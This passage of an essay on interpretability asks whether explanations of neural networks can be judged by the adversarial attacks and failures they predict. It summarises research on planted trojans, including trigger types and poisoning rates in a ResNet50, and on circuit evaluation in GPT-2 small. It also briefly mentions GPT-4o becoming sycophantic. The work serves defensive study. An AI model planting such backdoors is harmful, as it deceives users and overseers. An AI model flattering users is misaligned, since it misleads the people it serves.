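This may not scale far. The shortest proofs guarantee a minimum accuracy of 70% or less for networks that are 99.9% accurate, partly because small unexplained errors add up. If a proof assumes the worst about how the errors in several components combine, its bound on the total error can be orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. These networks have only one layer, and Gross and colleagues expect the same problem across the layers of larger networks.

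A guarantee of 95.3% also leaves nearly 800,000 lists uncovered and doesn't identify which ones the network gets wrong. The interpretation is more helpful for finding them. Gross and colleagues found that the copying step is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, so lists made entirely of such numbers are a good place to look for failures. But there are only 2,401 of those lists, and the networks get about 13,000 wrong on average, so most of the errors must lie elsewhere. Lists whose largest number is only slightly above the others, such as one 41 and three 40s, would be worth checking next.

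### Failures that nobody can describe

A network may also have failures that people can't put into words. Casper concluded in 2023, largely from research on non-robust features, that image classifiers use patterns people may never understand intuitively. He added that a full explanation may still be possible, though probably not in terms of intuitive features.

The evidence, most of which concerns image classifiers, doesn't show that people could never understand these patterns. The experiments show that people don't see them, but a better notation or tool might still make them intelligible. Casper also notes that training networks to resist adversarial examples tends to make them easier to interpret, so the difficulty may depend on the training method. But the weaker claim, that current networks use some features nobody can describe, is well supported and is enough to create a problem for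 the standard. If a person has to describe the failure in words, only explanations of features that people have words for can meet the standard.

One remedy is to accept a rule in place of a verbal description. The mask that Pearce and colleagues built for the digit 3 doesn't look like a 3, but they can use algebra to calculate it and to predict which images it will fail on. Someone else could apply the rule to new images without first running the network on them. Ordinary gradient search doesn't allow this, because it runs the network at every step.

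The rule also has to follow from a claim about what some part of the network does. Otherwise Garg and Beck's classifier would count as an interpretation. It predicts failures fairly well, but people can use it without knowing what it detects.

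## Whether the test measures explanation

Garg and Beck's classifier predicts failures without explaining them, and a critic might suspect that many attacks also fail to explain what they find. An attack can follow every rule about baselines and reporting and still measure the network's fragility or the attacker's skill rather than how well the network is understood. It may also show only that someone can control the network without understanding it.

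The objection about fragility is correct for comparisons of attacks on different networks. Suppose researchers understand two dog classifiers equally well, but one has been trained to resist adversarial examples. They will produce fewer successful attacks on that one. Researchers therefore can't use success rates to rank interpretations of different networks, but they can use them to rank interpretations of the same network, as Gandelsman and colleagues did when they compared two ways of interpreting CLIP's neurons.

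The attacker's skill matters in a similar way. An attacker who knows that a neuron connects igloos with clean rooms still has to work out how large to make the igloo and which corridor to paste it into. A patient attacker with a vague interpretation may therefore do better than a hasty one with an exact interpretation. Differences in skill matter less if the same people build attacks from both real and swapped interpretations.

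Better experimental controls don't answer the objection that someone can control a system without understanding it. A person may discover that hitting an old television restores the picture without knowing what is wrong with it. Whether an adversarial attack shows only this kind of control depends on what counts as an explanation, which philosophers of science have debated since the 1940s.

### Predicting and explaining

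In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that to explain an event is to deduce a description of it from particular facts and at least one general law. In the snout example, the law could be that the network answers "dog" whenever a picture clearly shows a dog's snout. Given the particular fact that this picture of a cat has such a snout pasted beside it, it follows that the network answers "dog". Hempel and Oppenheim thought that explanation and prediction differ only in whether someone makes this deduction after or before seeing the answer. If they were right, the critic's charge fails, because anyone who deduces a failure from a law about the network has already explained it.

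Hempel was more cautious in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). He still held that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but left open whether every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. His example was Koplik spots, small spots inside the cheeks that reliably precede the other symptoms of measles. A doctor can predict measles from them, but they don't seem to explain it.

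Other philosophers offered more counterexamples. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow. We can deduce either length from the other, but only the flagpole explains the shadow. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it. In 1971, Wesley Salmon gave the example of a man who takes his wife's birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. The law that people who take the pills don't become pregnant is true of him, but the pills aren't the reason he doesn't become pregnant.

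Michael Scriven attacked the other half of the thesis with paresis, a late form of syphilis. Only people with untreated syphilis develop it, but most of them never do. Syphilis explains why a patient has paresis, although nobody could have predicted it from the syphilis. (Hempel replied that such an explanation is incomplete.)

These examples affect how to interpret an attack. If an attacker predicts that striped wooden deckchairs will fool the network, the stripes may matter while the wood is irrelevant, like the pills. Varying one property at a time would reveal this. Scriven's example is a reason to tolerate low success rates, since a shared neuron may explain why CLIP mistook some pictures of ships for trucks even though it got most such pictures right. The barometer example is the most worrying, because a component's activity might accompany a failure that something else causes.

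### Prediction without a cause

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found something close to a barometer in small transformers that classify strings of brackets. They trained 270 of these networks on strings that two different rules label identically. The counting rule accepts a string with equally many opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, at every position j,

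o(j) ≥ c(j)

where o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to that point. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a network could label them all correctly using either rule. The string "())(" separates the rules, because it has two brackets of each kind but by the third character it has closed more than it has opened.

Li and colleagues tried to predict which rule a network would apply to such strings by examining its attention on ordinary ones. They looked for heads whose attention separates positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones from all other positions. Networks with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. A designer who wanted properly nested brackets could use this to predict failures, expecting networks without such a head to accept "())(".

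Ablating the heads showed that some types worked against the nesting rule, even though their presence predicted that the network would follow it. In a second experiment, 79 transformers turned English statements into questions. The attention pattern again predicted which rule a network would follow on unfamiliar sentences, but ablation did not change the network's behaviour on those sentences. The pattern therefore seems to be a by-product of whatever makes the network follow the rule.

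Li and colleagues accept this. They describe their aim as instrumentalist, meaning that they judge a scientific concept by what it predicts, whether or not it names a real cause. They point out that geneticists also learn a lot from correlations. But they found their correlation by comparing many networks, and someone who wants to understand one large language model can't train hundreds more like it. Some of the results can also be predicted from the number of layers, without looking inside the networks, since no one-layer network learned the nesting rule. However, Li and colleagues report that attention patterns add information beyond the training settings.

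The researchers also found one-layer networks that classified the new strings entirely by their first bracket. That rule mislabels half the strings a network should reject, yet these networks were at least 99% accurate on ordinary data, so they can't have been using it there. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early in training and that the networks suppress it on familiar strings. An explanation based only on familiar strings would have missed the rule, however closely it matched the networks' behaviour on them.

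Causal evidence still seems to help in other settings. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, which found that a network's causal features predicted its errors in simulated unfamiliar conditions better than its non-causal features did. Lee and colleagues suggest basing predictions on the input transformations to which a network is invariant. Researchers then only have to choose suitable transformations, without identifying what each component does.

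### What would have happened otherwise

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward argued that an explanation shows how an outcome depends on its causes, so it must let us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. He defined causes using interventions. An intervention on X changes X in a way that can affect the outcome only through X. Pushing down a barometer's needle doesn't cause a storm, so the needle's position doesn't explain why a storm occurs.

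Woodward's account is more favorable to attackers than the critic might expect, because it counts information that is useful for control as explanatory. Someone who pastes a snout beside a cat learns one change that would alter the network's answer, but that alone is a shallow explanation. A deeper one would cover what happens when the snout is smaller, upside down or partly hidden.

Woodward's account also limits what an attack shows about a component. Pasting in a snout can show that the network's answer depends on snouts, but it changes the activity of many neurons, so it isn't an intervention on any one of them. To test whether the dependence runs through a particular neuron, a researcher could hold that neuron at its original activity and repeat the attack.

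Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks argued in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2005) that scientists need theories that are intelligible to them, meaning that they can recognise a theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculations. One of their examples is the kinetic theory of gases. Someone who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

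The bracket circuit that Gao and colleagues found does very well by this criterion. Anyone who knows that the network averages where it should count can see that a very long list will fool it. The digit masks do less well because the attacker has to compute a pseudoinverse. Even so, the attacker can see without calculation that images with the opposite sign will resist the attack.

The criterion also weakens the complaint that the test depends on the attacker's skill. If understanding is an ability, an attacker who is better at seeing what an interpretation implies also understands the network better. The test then measures the person and the interpretation together, so anyone who wants to credit the interpretation itself should have several people build attacks from it.

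### Flaws planted on purpose

These accounts describe what an explanation should do, but not how to tell whether a particular explanation of a network is right. Planting a trojan avoids this problem, because whoever planted it knows the trigger and the wrong answer it produces. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper and another group of colleagues planted 12 trojans in a ResNet50 and measured how well interpretability methods helped people find them.

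| Kind of trojan | Trigger | How often it worked | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (4) | A small picture pasted into the image | 92–98% | A smiley face produces "bullfrog" |
| Style (4) | The whole image redrawn in another style | 82–100% | Elephant skin produces "ice cream" |
| Natural feature (4) | An object already in the photograph | 31–43% | A fork produces "cicada" |

They planted the trojans by retraining the network with a few altered or relabelled images. For each patch and style trojan they altered about one image in 3,000, and for each natural feature they relabelled about one in 1,500. The network's accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

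They tested nine methods that synthesise or select features to make the network give a chosen answer. Seven came from earlier work, including the feature-level adversaries. The other two were SNAFUE and a version of the feature-level adversaries that retrains the image generator. Each method supplied ten pictures per trojan. For each method, a hundred people looked at its pictures and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Another hundred did the same with the pictures from all nine methods together.

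With the best single method, people chose correctly 49% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, 49% would mean that about 42% recognised it. Combining all nine methods gave a better result, but the difference was not statistically significant. No method worked for the style trojans.

Pictures of the inner neurons most strongly linked to the target class helped people less than pictures of the class output itself. Casper and his colleagues suggest this is because a trigger usually activates a pattern across several neurons, many of which also respond to irrelevant things. They also tested 16 methods for highlighting the parts of an image that influenced the network's answer, using images that already contained the trigger. Only one, which covers parts of the image and measures the effect on the answer,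 consistently beat an ordinary edge detector.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that used the same network. The first challenge was to beat the 49% with a new method, and Yun's team set a new record with a modified version of the image-generator method. The second was to find, by any means, four more trojans whose triggers the organisers had kept secret. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Of the five entries, two found all four, two found three, and one that used SNAFUE found only the spoon.

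The two entries that found everything were Yun's and Nicolson's, which ranks written concepts by how strongly they influence a class. Both methods include a comparison with a clean network, which helps to separate planted associations from ordinary ones. A person looking for natural flaws can't make this comparison, because they have no copy of the network without those flaws.

The scoring can also penalise correct findings. The trigger for "punching bag" was the potted plant, but the SNAFUE entry guessed boxing gloves, which a network trained on ordinary photographs may well associate with punching bags. The same entry guessed a barrel for "drum", where the trigger was a carrot. These guesses might be useful to someone who wanted to explain this network, but the benchmark counts them as mistakes.

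### How closely planted flaws resemble natural ones

The natural-feature trojans are the most realistic, because the network learns them much as it learns its other associations. It learns to associate forks with "cicada" just as an ordinary network learns to associate forks with food. Like many natural flaws, a trojan also goes undetected when the test set doesn't contain its trigger.

Casper and his colleagues warn that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong association, so finding a trojan may be much easier than ordinary debugging. This warning applies more to the patches than to the natural features, which worked less than half of the time. The researchers also chose triggers that the public would recognise. Natural flaws may involve patterns that nobody has a word for, or a combination of several ordinary things.

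Planted flaws may be harder to find than natural ones in one respect, because the link they create, such as between a fork and a cicada, is arbitrary. Natural copy/paste attacks work best between related classes, where a person can make a sensible guess.

Casper and his colleagues don't treat failure on the benchmark as strong evidence that a tool is worthless, and the competition report calls trojans a "basic sanity check". The benchmark addresses the complaint about fragility, since it tests all the methods on the same network with the same flaws. It addresses the complaint about explanation less well, because people only had to recognise a trigger, not explain how a fork leads the network to output "cicada".

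### The model's own mistakes

Researchers can also check an explanation against a network's natural errors, which they can find by running the network. If a circuit explains how a model performs a task, it should make the same mistakes as the model. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this by running circuits alone and comparing their answers with those of the whole model. They calculated agreement separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong.

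One of the circuits, which Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, works out who receives an object by suppressing the repeated name. The model preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 new prompts. Zhang and colleagues ran the circuit alone by replacing all other attention activity in three ways. The last column uses only correct answers where the model's margin between the two names was about as small as for its errors.

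| Replacement activity | Faithfulness | Right answers reproduced | Errors reproduced | Right answers reproduced, small margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over other prompts | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| Taken from one other prompt | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% | 71.3% |
| Constants fitted to match the model | 0.906 | About 100% | 10.0% | 98.4% |

Faithfulness here compares the circuit's average score gap between the two names with the model's, on a scale where a circuit with no components scores 0 and the whole model scores 1. When average activity replaces the components outside the circuit, the circuit scores 0.956 but reproduces only 15.2% of the model's errors. Since there are only two names, it gives the right answer on the other 84.8%. Choosing a name at random would reproduce about half of the errors.

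Overall agreement doesn't show this because the model makes so few errors. From these figures, the circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts. A program that always gave the right name would agree with the model on 99.1% without reproducing any of its errors.

The comparison by margin matters because the model is often nearly undecided when it makes a mistake, so a slightly inaccurate circuit could easily reverse the answer even if it included everything important. If small margins fully explained the circuit's poor performance on errors, it would do equally badly on right answers with small margins, but it does better on those. With average activity, comparing by margin reduces the gap between right answers and errors only from 84 to 80 percentage points. With activity from another prompt, the gap shrinks more, from 50.5 to 31.3 points.

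For some other tasks, small margins account for much more. Zhang and colleagues used an automated method to extract circuits for multiple-choice science questions. One circuit, with 2% of the connections in a Llama model, reproduced 80.0% of right answers and 54.9% of errors. But it reproduced only 46.7% of right answers with similarly small margins, so it was no worse at reproducing errors than other close decisions. In several larger circuits from a Gemma model, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained after adjusting for margins. On a Python documentation task, one circuit reproduced errors slightly more often than right answers even before this adjustment.

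Zhang and colleagues then searched for attention heads to restore to the GPT-2 small circuit at particular positions in the sentence, rewarding additions that reproduced the model's errors and penalising those that spoiled right answers. After adding 63 head-and-position combinations to the original 26, they tested the expanded circuit on 26,000 held-out prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong. The share of errors the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement with the model on right answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%.

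The larger circuit has more than three times as many parts, so some of the improvement might come from size alone. Random additions of the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of errors, which suggests that size accounts for only part of the improvement. Adding a constant to the score of the repeated name reproduced 20% of errors.

Some of the missing computation depends on the object being given, which has no role in choosing the name in the original account. On the 137 errors that only the larger circuit reproduced, Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads read from the object with what they would have read from the word "snack". This restored the right name in 107 cases. In 68 of those, the correction disappeared when the researchers kept the output of the S-inhibition heads fixed, so much of the object's influence seems to pass through heads that were already in the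 original circuit.

### When the two tests disagree

Wang and colleagues used their interpretation of this circuit to design an attack. They mentioned the recipient's name twice, which made the model choose the wrong name far more often. This result supports their interpretation, but the circuit's poor reproduction of the model's errors is evidence against it.

The tests give different results partly because they involve different mistakes. The attack strongly manipulates the mechanism that the circuit describes, so smaller influences hardly matter. The model's natural errors occur when those smaller influences happen to outweigh the main mechanism, even though it is working normally. A successful attack can therefore show that the described mechanism is important even if the circuit leaves out a lot.

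The two studies also test different versions of the explanation. Wang and colleagues predicted the attack from a description in words, whereas Zhang and colleagues ran a set of heads with the rest of the network's attention disabled. Nainani and colleagues had found that the circuit alone did better than the whole model on sentences like those in the attack. So the isolated circuit partly avoids the failures that people predicted from its description.

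Error reproduction can't replace the attack test, though, because a complete copy of a network reproduces all of its errors without explaining them. Zhang and colleagues consider exact reproduction necessary for an explanation but not sufficient. Like the attack test, error reproduction also can't be used on a network that makes no mistakes.

The choice of replacement activity also complicates the results. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits. The circuit with the better standard faithfulness score matched the model's behaviour less well in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the extraction method. They attribute this partly to the replacement activity, which gives the circuit's components inputs unlike those they normally receive. When they restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 misranked pairs they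 had selected, 96 of the rankings reversed. However, their own measure of behaviour also relies on replacement activity, so it isn't a fully independent check.

There may also be no single circuit for a task. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, extracted circuits from transformers that predict the next step of a simple proof. Two versions of the network appeared to share most of the attention heads they used when a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores, but they appeared to share far fewer when ties were broken at random. They conclude that preserving a behaviour isn't enough to identify one circuit as its explanation.

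### Attacking the explanation

Instead of attacking the network, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for inputs that the explanation gets wrong, which is arguably a more direct test of whether it explains the network. They ran three published circuits on 1,000 inputs, each with replacement activity from 1,000 other inputs, and measured how far the circuit's predictions were from the model's. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

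D = Σₖ M(k) log [ M(k) / C(k) ]

where M(k) and C(k) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to next word k. It is zero if the two agree completely, and large if the circuit considers the model's likely words very unlikely.

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the recipient's name | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Completing Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
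| Finishing a range of years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The name circuit did worst on a quite ordinary sentence, in which Tiffany and Sean go to the house and Sean gives a basketball to someone. The model strongly predicts "Tiffany", but the circuit's top prediction is "them". The circuit for years matched the model much better. It completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", where the answer must be later than 94. Even in its ten worst cases, its top prediction was the same as the model's.

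uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the name circuit's worst sentences involve a kiss or a necklace. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. But all ten of the worst sentences have a man giving something to a woman, including the four about basketballs, so the names may matter as much as the objects. Exchanging the names while keeping the objects would help to separate these explanations.

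The test behind these results was also harsher than usual because the replacement activity could come from a sentence about a different place and object. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso allowed only the names to differ, the mean for the name circuit fell from 5.15 to 0.59. Some ordinary sentences still produced very large differences, with the worst more than 15 standard deviations above the mean.

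Researchers can also use the method to estimate how bad a circuit's rare cases are. With about 1,050 independent samples, they can be 95% confident that the value at the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. This limits how bad 99% of cases are likely to be, but not the worst 1%, where an adversary would look.

This study and Zhang and colleagues' study both suggest that the object matters more than the original circuit implies. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi had noticed something similar when GPT-2 small did badly on sentences about keys. Someone could build a new attack by choosing objects that shift the model towards the giver's name, then testing them in new sentences. Finding where an explanation fails can therefore help researchers find failures of the network that the explanation didn't predict.

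### If attack success became the target

If journals and funders judged interpretations by how many attacks they produced, researchers would have good reason to study fragile networks and pairs of classes that are easy to confuse. They could also raise their success rates with better image generators and automated searches like SNAFUE, without understanding the networks any better. Mechanisms that work well would get less attention, although anyone deciding whether a network is safe needs to understand those too.

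*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* acknowledges this danger for its own benchmark, repeating the warning that benchmarks shape a field "for better or for worse" and recommending more than one. The individual methods that performed best on the benchmark all came from research on adversarial attacks. This may mean that such methods are informative, or only that they suit a task about finding triggers.

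The case for usefulness is still strong. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) wants the field to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to improving a model. He admits that this could narrow the field's mission but considers it a good bet, and he wants deep theoretical work to continue alongside it.

Potts gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic. People noticed this from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and its instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AI systems trying to expose its weaknesses, while investing in interpretability for the longer term. For anyone who values attacks mainly for finding dangerous faults, an interpretation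 is therefore useful only if it finds failures that such a team would have missed or taken much longer to find.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues argue more broadly for usefulness in a 2026 position paper, *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. They used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences. The model classified 77% as proposing new methods, 56% as claiming to test faithfulness and only 11% as including studies with users. These figures are approximate, since its answers matched people's on 88% of a sample of 25. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44.1% said that not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation was a problem.

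They want researchers to test whether explanations help people with particular tasks, such as debugging or auditing. They think faithfulness is usually necessary but not enough, because a correct explanation can be too coarse to help anyone. Their criticism is mainly of methods that are presented as useful, and they exempt work on a network's internals done mainly for scientific understanding. Their position therefore supports judging a debugging tool by the bugs it helps people find, but gives no reason to reject a careful account of a circuit because nobody has used it to attack the network.

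Attack success is easier to measure than explanation, because anyone can count how often an attack works, while philosophers still disagree about what an explanation is. But it isn't necessarily the right measure. A company that wants to fix a classifier needs to know whether removing the stripe association stops the deckchair attack from working without harming the recognition of zebras. An auditor needs to know how the network will behave on untried inputs, including those it should get right. A successful attack is some evidence in both cases, but repairing the network or predicting its answers on a random sample of new inputs would test the interpretation more directly.
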